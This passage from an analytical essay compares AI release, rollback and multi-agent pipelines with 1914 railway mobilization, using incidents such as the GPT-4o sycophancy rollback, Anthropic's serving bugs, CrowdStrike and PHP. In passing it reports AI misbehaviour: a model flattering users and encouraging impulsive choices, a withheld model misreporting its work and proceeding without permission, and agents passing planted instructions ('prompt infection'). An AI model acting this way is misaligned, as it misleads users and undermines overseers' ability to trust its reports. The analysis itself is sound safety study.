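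Maas allowed for exceptions. A court that uses an algorithm's advice still sets sentences at its own pace, which gives someone a chance to spot a mistake.

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, turned similar ideas into rating scales. They found malicious intent in only eight of 92 incidents in a public database, so they concentrated on accidents. An assessor scores coupling and complexity from 1 to 5, then considers whether people could intervene: how long the AI's output takes to have an effect, how visible the system's state is, how often anyone looks at it, and how "correctable" it is. Correctability is high if operators can switch the AI off without disrupting everything else, or if a backup can quickly take over. They advise repeating the assessment with different boundaries around the system, which would also be useful in studying 1914.

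This work is mainly about AI that is already in use. Its argument about speed has little bearing on releases, because a model that answers in seconds can still come from a pipeline that takes months. Its argument about complexity has held up much better, as several recent failures show.

### From a trained model to its users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI had made five major updates in about a year. For each, it took a model already trained on a large body of text and trained it further on examples of good answers. The model then wrote its own answers, various "reward signals" scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. Staff tested many small changes separately and combined them into one candidate.

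OpenAI then tested the candidate in several ways. Automated tests measured its mathematics, coding and conversation. Experts talked to it to see whether it behaved sensibly, which the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a launch. For its most capable models, OpenAI also checked whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and asked people to try to make them misbehave. The last step was an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other people's. This is a limited form of *staged release*, in which a developer gives a new version to a small share of users first and widens access if no fault appears.

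Serving the model means running it on thousands of computers. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three makes of chip and also sells access through two cloud companies, according to its *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). Each make needs its own adjustments, but customers expect the same answers from all of them.

The table asks of each step what earlier sections asked of the railways.

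| Step | Can it wait? | Can it change places? | Can part of it stop alone? | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes, a finished model is a stored file | No, the other steps need the model | Yes | Yes, by going back to an earlier copy |
| Testing | Yes | Individual tests can | Yes | Nothing to undo |
| Staged release | Yes | It should follow testing, but a developer can skip it | Yes, by share of users | Yes, by returning those users to the old version |
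| Serving | No, users expect an answer within seconds | No | Yes, one model or one type of chip | Only for future answers |
| Monitoring | Not safely | It runs alongside serving | Yes, but faults then go unseen | Nothing to undo |
| Update | Usually, though security fixes are urgent | Often | Yes, if staff know which change is at fault | Yes, if the earlier version still works |
| Withdrawal | It depends on the danger | It can come at any point after release | Yes, one model at a time | Yes, by switching the model back on |

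Serving is the only step at which a short delay is itself a failure. Earlier steps can wait. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the launch had been due in October. The model was less lazy, but it was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes continued with a task without asking permission. Cancelling the release presumably cost OpenAI money and lost it some ground to competitors, but it left nothing stranded partway, as halting a mobilization in 1914 could have left trains.

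A withdrawal three months earlier was much more abrupt. On 12 June 2026, at 5.21 p.m., Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had been out for three days (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the same day that it had to disable both models for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026), presumably because it had no quick way to tell who was a foreign national. Its other models stayed available.

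Anthropic could stop a single model, but it had no way to stop serving only one group of people. Russia's generals had made a similar objection to a partial mobilization. For them, doing more than the government asked was the dangerous choice, whereas for Anthropic it was the cautious one, although it annoyed customers.

### Finding the fault

OpenAI began releasing a GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI was sure that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. On Monday it started a *rollback*, replacing the faulty version with the earlier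 one, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday.

The tests had missed the problem. The automated ones looked good, but none of them measured flattery. People often like flattery, and the users in the A/B test liked the new version. Some of the expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the numbers and launched it.

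OpenAI thinks the GPT-4o update pushed the model towards flattery by combining several changes that had each seemed to be an improvement. One was a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating a large model as a single component, because that hides the many parts and human choices inside it, as happened here with several interacting changes. Perrow would probably not have called the update a normal accident, though, because the company overrode a warning sign that people had noticed.

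A longer staged release might not have helped much either. OpenAI had tried the update on a small group, which approved of it. Staging limits how many people a fault can reach, but it reveals only the faults the developer has thought to measure.

Anthropic had a harder problem that summer, with three faults at once:

- From 5 August 2025, a routing error sent about 0.8 percent of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change in how it spread work between servers made this far worse, and the share peaked at 16 percent on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a much worse time than others.
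- From 25 August, a wrong setting on one type of chip occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into code.
- On 25 or 26 August, new code for choosing the next word exposed a bug in the software that translates Anthropic's programs for the same chips. The most likely word sometimes vanished from the choices.

The third fault had existed for months. In December 2024 engineers added a workaround for a related problem, which also hid the deeper bug. They removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the cause. This partly supports Maas's warning about safety devices, although here the workaround did harm by concealing a fault, and the trouble started when engineers removed it. The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

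Because the faults affected different models, chips and users, the complaints contradicted one another and seemed random. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows how slowly the company came to understand the faults. On 9 September it reported that it had found and resolved two separate faults, and three days later it found that the second also affected another model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that outside engineers thought the incident showed how hard it is to run one service on three kinds of hardware.

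Some invented numbers show why the routing error was so hard to see at first. Suppose users complain about 1 percent of good answers and 10 percent of bad ones. If 0.8 percent of answers are bad, the complaint rate rises from 1 percent to 1.072 percent, and it takes about 76,000 answers to distinguish that rise from chance (using the common standard of two standard errors). If 16 percent are bad, the rate rises to 2.44 percent, and about 190 answers are enough. The share of bad answers is 20 times larger, so the number needed is 400 (20²) times smaller.

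Anthropic serves millions of users, so it had plenty of answers to count. But the ordinary complaint rate drifts from day to day for reasons unrelated to faults, and that drift would hide a change of 0.072 percentage points. Staged release is more useful here because a developer that makes a change for only some users can compare them with everyone else on the same day.

### The same trouble in 2026

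After these faults Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, and said it would run them continuously on the systems that customers use. In spring 2026 it had a very similar experience. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints, mostly from programmers, to three changes in the products built around its models:

- On 4 March it reduced the amount of reasoning that Claude Code, its programming tool, did by default, because some users were waiting so long that the screen seemed frozen. This was a deliberate choice that turned out to be unpopular.
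- On 26 March it introduced a way to save money on conversations that had been idle for over an hour, by clearing the model's old reasoning once. A bug made the software clear it again at every turn, so the model kept forgetting why it was doing things.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt telling the model to be brief. Together with other changes to the prompt, this made its code worse.

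Once again each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like signs of a general decline. Two unrelated experiments hid the memory bug from Anthropic's own staff. It had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and engineers needed more than a week to find it. When they later had two of their models review the faulty code, only the newer one found the bug.

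Anthropic seems to have learned something from the 2025 faults. Those were in the infrastructure that runs the models, which worked properly this time, while the new faults were in the products. This fits Perrow's account of complex systems, in which organizations tend to guard against the last combination of failures and then meet a different one. The company has since promised gradual releases and a waiting period for any change that might make the model less capable.

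Developers also use system prompts for emergency repairs. OpenAI's prompt change on that Sunday night in April 2025 reduced the flattery within hours, well before the rollback was complete. But an emergency prompt change gets far less testing than Anthropic's one-line instruction to be brief, which did harm even though weeks of internal testing had found no problem.

Both companies published detailed accounts of what had gone wrong, which is better than Maas feared in 2018, though each company decided what to include.

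### Undoing a release and undoing its effects

The clearest example of an incomplete rollback comes from ordinary software. CrowdStrike, a security company, makes a program that watches Windows computers for signs of an attack. It released new versions in stages, first to its own staff, then to volunteers and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company also sent small files describing new kinds of attack, and these skipped the stages because attackers move quickly.

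At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, one of these files went out with 21 pieces of information, but the program was built to take 20. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a checking tool should have caught the mistake but had a bug, and staff trusted it partly because four earlier files of the same type had worked. Windows crashed on the machines that loaded the file. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number at 8.5 million, less than one percent of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to organizations that run critical services. Staying a version behind for safety did not protect customers whose version could read the file.

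CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes, which protected every machine that had not yet loaded it. Many of the others could not start properly and download the correction, so people had to repair them by hand, and recovery took days. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) says the company introduced automated repairs on 22 July. It says more than 97 percent of the company's programs on Windows were back online by 24 July and about 99 percent by 29 July, which is within the normal weekly variation. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages too.

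| Fault | Reached users | Withdrawn or fixed | Time | What remained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's file | 19 July 2024, 04:09 UTC | 05:27 UTC | 78 minutes | Machines that people had to repair |
| GPT-4o flattery | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 5 days | Bad advice that users had already taken |
| Anthropic's routing error | 5 August 2025 | 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September | 30 to 44 days | Poor answers and faulty code |
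| Claude Code, less reasoning | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days | Weaker code |
| Claude Code, memory bug | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days | Muddled code, wasted usage allowances |
| Claude Code, instruction to be brief | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days | Weaker code |

Williams and Yampolskiy advise repeating the assessment for each thing an AI can affect, and the CrowdStrike fault shows why. It was very easy to correct on CrowdStrike's own servers but hard to correct on a crashed computer in a hospital or an airport.

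Damage from AI models is harder to see than damage from CrowdStrike's update, because CrowdStrike's customers knew which machines were broken. Rolling back GPT-4o did not help anyone who had quarrelled with their family on its advice over the weekend, and OpenAI has no list of such people. Code that Claude wrote badly in August 2025 stayed in users' programs until somebody noticed it. In April 2026 Anthropic reset its subscribers' usage limits, which compensated them for the inconvenience but did not fix any code.

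### Hosted models and published weights

All these rollbacks were possible because the company still controlled the faulty product. A *hosted* model stays on computers that the developer controls or uses by arrangement. Some developers instead publish a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run the model.

Nobody can recall published weights. The developer can release a better version and ask websites to remove the old file, but it cannot delete the copies people have already made or stop them from changing the model and passing it on. Paul Roetzer, whom Marketing AI Institute quotes on the GPT-4o affair, pointed out that OpenAI could not have rolled the model back if it had been open. Publishing the weights is a single step, but a developer can still stage the release by hosting the model for a few months first.

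For the people who use the model, however, published weights loosen the coupling. A company that runs its own copy does not get unexpected updates that change the model's personality, and it can test a new version for as long as it likes before switching. An order like the one that shut down Fable 5 would not have affected it either, at least in the short run. But it gets corrections only if it installs them.

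Which arrangement is safer depends on the danger. Published weights are a reasonable protection against a supplier that makes mistakes or suddenly disappears. For a model that could seriously help someone planning an attack, it matters much more that nobody can recall the weights, since one attacker with a copy may be enough.

### Compared with a railway timetable

A hosted model's release pipeline is much more loosely coupled than a mobilization. The German plan required the army to capture a fortress by the third day, but a developer's deadlines come mostly from competitors and customers, and it can miss them without breaking the model. It can also return to the earlier version if it has maintained that version and has enough computers to run it. A developer that retires its old models to save money gives up this option, roughly as Moltke did when he stopped updating the plan for deploying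 in the east.

Partial changes are also easier with AI releases. A developer can try a change on a tenth of its users at any time and compare the results, whereas Conrad could not send a tenth of his swing force to Galicia as an experiment.

Straub knew which trains he would have to turn round, whereas Anthropic's engineers spent weeks in 2025 and again in 2026 working out which change to reverse. Once they had identified a change, they could almost always reverse it within days. A hosted model's pipeline therefore belongs in the loosely coupled, complex part of Perrow's chart, where he placed research and development firms. Systems that send updates automatically to everyone at once, as CrowdStrike's did, belong in the tightly coupled part.

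Perrow recommended leaving decisions in complex, loosely coupled systems to the people closest to the work. At OpenAI in April 2025, those people were the expert testers who thought the new GPT-4o felt slightly off. The company has since said it will block a launch based on such judgements, even when the measurements look good.

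## How failures and pressures spread between AI systems and developers

In 1914 each army could have halted its own trains, but the greater danger was how its neighbours would respond. A hosted AI model is also fairly easy to stop, but it may be part of a larger system that is harder to stop. Many services can run on one model or supplier, AI agents can pass mistakes to other agents, and developers can react to their rivals. Shared suppliers and connected agents are more like the physical links within one country's mobilization, while rivalry between developers is more like the reactions between Russia and Germany.

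### Many services on one model

A company that builds its product on another company's model can lose access to it. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, all its customers lost it on the same day and knew they had. A mistake that every copy of a model makes is much harder to notice. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this "monoculture collapse", in which agents that use similar models all fail on the same inputs. In Perrow's terms, it is a common-mode failure.

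A system of checks can be much weaker when the checkers share a model. Suppose, for illustration, that three AI reviewers each miss 10 percent of the errors in a set of documents. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.1 percent of the errors (0.1³). But if they run on the same model, and half of the errors each reviewer misses are of a kind that model never notices, all three will miss at least 5 percent, or at least 50 times as many. A fourth reviewer running on the same model would hardly help.

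The size of the shared part depends on the models and the task. Reid and colleagues provide methods for investigating it but no general figure. The best recent example of a hidden common dependence comes from ordinary software, although AI helped expose it.

### The PHP patches of October 2026

About 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP, according to Booth and Down (2026) in *Flaw in PHP computer language leads to shutdown of websites around world*. On 21 October 2026, PHP's maintainers released emergency patches for two critical flaws. Under the right conditions, either flaw let an attacker run programs on a server without a password.

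The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains how one of these flaws worked. PHP limits the memory that a request to a website can use. If a request hit this limit at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind, later treat it as valid and corrupt the server's memory. Perrow thought designers would miss this sort of interaction, in which a safeguard causes harm because of when it acts.

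*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that an outside audit had already found the flaw in 2024. The developers worried that a fix might break existing software, create new ways to crash servers or require changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree on what to do. Because nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, work on it stalled and restarted for months. It became urgent only after AI companies reviewed the code in August 2026. The memo about the relief valve at Davis-Besse had stalled in a similar way before the Three Mile Island accident.

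The release went badly. The foundation had planned to keep the flaws secret until the patches were ready, but word leaked, and the foundation accused the company Chainguard of breaking the agreement (Gooding, 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*). Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days earlier. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had installed. Companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline. TechRadar's *PHP security crisis* lists Wikipedia and the Internet Archive among the affected sites.

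The dependence was complex in Perrow's sense, since many operators did not know they had it. It was less tightly coupled than the alarm suggested, because each operator could close a site, patch it and reopen it without waiting for anyone else, and a closed site did not force its neighbours to close. Operators still had little time to test the patch on a few machines first, since attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it repairs.

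Attackers used the flaws, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no mass attacks. In December, Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) asked whether the scramble had been a real emergency or an overreaction. The absence of mass attacks cannot settle that, because the closures and quick patching may have prevented them.

### Seven outages in a week

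Three weeks after the PHP patches, a series of large organizations had computer problems. The table is based on *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026).

| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft's email and office services | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer |
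| 13 November | The Federal Aviation Administration's network, which stopped flights across the United States for over four hours | A network malfunction |
| 16 November | United Airlines' systems | None given |
| 16 November | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple's music, app and customer care services | An internal update |
| 17 November | Sign-ins at Marriott | A "technical issue" |
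| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance |

People quickly looked for a common cause. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) reported that the cluster of outages had set off panic buying. But the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its own. These statements come from the organizations that had the outages, so they are weaker evidence than an independent investigation, but stronger than the timing of the outages alone.

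Clusters also occur by chance more often than people expect. Suppose an average of two outages a week are large enough to make the national news, and that they are all independent. The chance of seven or more in a given week is then about 0.45 percent, so it happens roughly once every four years, and more often if any seven days in a row count as a week. After three big failures, reporters probably also notice a fourth that they would otherwise have ignored, such as trouble signing in to a hotel chain's app.

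One of the seven does have a plausible connection with AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems, including the NSA's, had not come back up after the patching that followed the PHP alert. If so, AI helped expose a flaw, and the urgent maintenance that followed disabled a network that no attacker had touched. The NSA described the work as "scheduled routine maintenance", which sounds less urgent, though both accounts could be true.

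Clayton's explanation does not apply to the others. Microsoft's faulty fix dates from the summer, before the PHP patches existed. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step in a chain of disaster is not evidence for the rest, and the same is true here. Treating the whole week as one tightly coupled system would have been the same kind of inference Joffre made when he concluded from a late telegram that Germany had been secretly preparing for a week.

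### How agents pass on an error

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that it plans a step, acts with its tools, observes the result and plans again. Companies are starting to connect agents that do different jobs. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a personnel agent that handles new employees has to coordinate with an IT agent that gives them access to computers and a finance agent that sets up their pay.

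Suppose the personnel agent misreads a contract and records a new assistant as the head of a department. The error could then spread as follows:

1. The agent writes the wrong job title in its output, in the same confident form as everything else. Nothing marks it as doubtful.
2. The IT agent receives this text as input. It has no reason to check the contract, so it gives the assistant access to confidential files.
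3. The finance agent sees the job title and the matching access rights, and treats the second as confirmation of the first, although both come from one misreading. Reid and colleagues call the tendency of agents to reinforce one another's errors "conformity bias".
4. The agents save the title in a shared memory. Agents that start work next month will read it there as an established fact.
5. Somebody notices the salary and corrects it. The access to the files remains until somebody thinks to look for it.

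Apart from the first misreading, no agent in this example has malfunctioned or disobeyed. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that testing models one at a time cannot show that a group of them is safe. They also describe "prompt infection", in which one model's output contains an instruction or a bias and the next model accepts it as valid.

The surest way to stop an error is to compare it with something outside the conversation. In the example, the IT agent could read the contract itself, or a person could approve access to confidential files. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that mistakes in software surface quickly because programmers can run a program and see whether it works, while checking legal work takes a qualified lawyer. They add that early errors in a long plan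 compound with each later step.

A company can also attach a record of origin to each message, so that the finance agent, or an engineer afterwards, could see that both pieces of evidence came from the same place. Alternatively, the company can appoint a supervising agent with the power to suspend the others. Bisconti and colleagues warn that a supervisor of the same kind as the agents it watches may share their blind spots, which is the same problem as with the three reviewers. They recommend different kinds of supervisor with separate powers.

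The number of connections matters as well. Imagine that each agent passes its work to four others, and that each recipient's check catches an error 70 percent of the time. An agent with the error then passes it on to 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 others on average. The error keeps growing, and after ten rounds about 32 agents have it. If the checks catch 80 percent, the average falls to 0.8 and the error dies out after reaching about five agents, including the first. Halving the connections works even better than improving the checks, since with two recipients and 70 percent checks, the error reaches between two and three agents. (This assumes that no two agents send to the same recipient and that the checks are independent, so a shared blind spot would make everything worse.)

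Having fewer connections limits the spread of corrections as well as errors, because both travel along the same routes. Bisconti and colleagues accept this trade-off. The American nuclear plants had a similar one, since their loose connections kept both disturbances and warnings from spreading.

### What researchers have measured

Most of this literature consists of classifications and predictions. Bisconti and colleagues call their list of risks "conceptual and preliminary" and leave the experiments to later work. They propose useful things to measure, such as the time an error takes to reach half the agents. They also state that risky events multiply faster than the number of agents, which is still an untested prediction. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) draws on the existing literature and two invented scenarios. In one, AI agents trade electricity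 on a power grid and may make the market unstable if many of them react to prices in the same way. This is plausible, but an invented scenario can't be used to estimate how often it would happen.

Bisconti and colleagues cite market simulations in which agents that were each acceptable on their own settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to. They also cite a benchmark in which the success of attempts to get around a model's safety training changed when several models judged the answers together. These results support the claim that groups of models can behave in ways that tests of single models do not predict. Neither result measures how far a factual mistake travels through a company's agents, so the five steps above are plausible, but how often they happen is unknown.

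Whether such a system is tightly coupled depends mostly on how its owner builds it. Agents can work in seconds, but their tasks can usually wait until morning, unlike a reactor's cooling. A company that lets its agents act immediately does so by choice, and it can add a pause before any step that would be hard to undo. Reid and colleagues' 2026 framework, which sorts systems by how much common authority the agents' owners have, shows where tight coupling is no longer mostly the owner's choice.

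| Who governs the agents | Example | Who can stop an error |
|---|---|---|
| One organization | An insurer's agents process claims internally | The insurer, by halting all of them |
| Several organizations, under agreed rules | Companies' agents trade on a shared platform | Each company can halt its own agents; the rest depends on the rules |
| Nobody | Agents deal with strangers' agents on the open internet | Each owner can withdraw, but nobody can halt the whole |

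The systems higher in the table resemble one country's railways, while those lower down resemble Europe as a whole. The insurer is like a general staff that can stop every train at once and restart them in the same order. On the open internet, an owner that withdraws its agents protects itself from some of the errors but does not stop those errors from spreading among the others.

Stock exchanges have dealt with a fast version of this problem. American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading seems to have played a part. Regulators responded with more circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices move too far. These stop every trader at the same moment, so nobody loses by stopping first, but no authority in July 1914 could halt all the armies at once.

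### Rivals and the railways

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe criticize the practice of sorting the dangers of AI into accidents, in which a system behaves in an unintended way, and misuse, in which somebody uses it to do harm. They add a third kind, structural risk, in which a technology changes the situation so that sensible people make dangerous choices. Their example is Europe's railways, which, according to one prominent interpretation, helped to cause the First World War because interlocking schedules forced quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilize. This was neither an accident nor misuse, since the railways had not broken down and nobody had used them improperly.

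Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still debate the example. "All-or-nothing" is too strong a description of the mobilizations, since Straub redirected a corps and the Kaiser halted a division. Several governments had also accepted the risk of war before any timetable came into force. Their main point still holds. German troops were in Belgium before the British cabinet had decided what to do, partly because the German trains ran on time.

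They also compare such situations to an avalanche, where asking why the slope was so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide. Both questions matter for 1914, because some of the people involved wanted a war.

In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency braking because they feared that frequent braking would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

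In this case, competition was an incentive that led to tighter coupling, but it was not itself a form of coupling. Uber's car had no connection with its rivals' cars, so a failure in one of theirs would not have affected it. But the rivals and the new chief executive gave Uber a reason to remove a safeguard. Removing it made Uber's own car more tightly coupled, because a mistake by the main system now led straight to a collision.

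The same can happen to developers' testing time. If two companies each test a new model for eight weeks, one may cut a week to release first, and the other may do the same. After four rounds, both test for four weeks and neither has gained on the other. Both have lost half the slack in their pipelines, although no technical process required it. The German railway section had begun to trade slack for speed in a similar way in 1913, with its faster timetable.

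Rivalry between developers is therefore a link of reaction, as it was between Russia and Germany. Managers can delay a response or decide not to respond, so the coupling is loose by Perrow's criteria. It could tighten if a company that responded late could never catch up, for example because the first company to reach some capability could hold the others back permanently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a military version in which AI allows one state to find and destroy another's hidden nuclear missiles, and the second state might feel that it had to use them early in a crisis. They leave open how plausible this is.

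### Anthropic's promise to pause

A promise to pause regardless of what competitors do is meant to stop pressure from spreading between rival developers. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. According to The Next Web, critics who organized a public statement against the company that November cited the decision.

The technology did not require the change, since training and release can both wait. But a company that pauses stands to lose money, staff and influence, and how much it loses depends on what its rivals do in the meantime. So if competitive pressure was the reason for the change, it was an incentive in this case too. The decision alone does not show how strong the pressure was, or whether Anthropic would have kept the promise if its competitors had made the same one.

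Dropping the promise made Anthropic's future conduct depend more on circumstances, including its rivals' behaviour, but the company can still choose to pause. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra that September without any agreement with its competitors, although withholding one disappointing model is a much smaller sacrifice than halting development.

The alternative to a unilateral promise to stop is a promise to stop if the others do. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say such agreements need a shared definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw the lines, the technical means to monitor them and the political means to punish anyone who crosses them. Europe had none of these for mobilization. The governments could not agree on whether Russia's measures of 26 July counted as mobilization.

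### The case for slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will put people under this kind of time pressure. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products and adopting those products, and they argue that adoption is slow because people and organizations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after the first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines.

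Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between having access to AI and using it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. Adoption should be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One widely sold program for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because it relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Experiences like this make hospitals careful, and regulators also require care. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society has a great deal of slack.

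The figures from 2024 are now too old to settle much, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has held up poorly in software. They wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared to be modest, but by August 2026, Reid and colleagues reported that organizations were already using agents to write code for their live products. Reid and colleagues also found that agents still struggle most in fields such as law, where nobody can check the work automatically, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

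In the PHP episode of October 2026, the Internet Archive would have been affected whether or not it had adopted AI itself, because somebody else had used an AI system to examine software on which the site depended. Slow adoption limits how quickly an organization can harm itself with AI, but it does not protect the organization from what other people discover with it. The PHP developers' slowness, which might have been a safeguard in a hospital, left a known flaw open for two years.

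Narayanan and Kapoor's other main claim is that people and organizations can keep control of AI, and that controlling it will become a growing part of their work. For single models, the events of 2026 mostly support this claim. OpenAI withheld a model it did not trust, and a government order removed another from use within hours. The claim is weaker for agents that belong to different owners, because Reid and colleagues expect failures among them that no single organization's controls can address. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that regulators can step in as such problems appear, citing the trading curbs introduced after the Flash Crash. The markets could withstand that delay because prices recovered the same afternoon.
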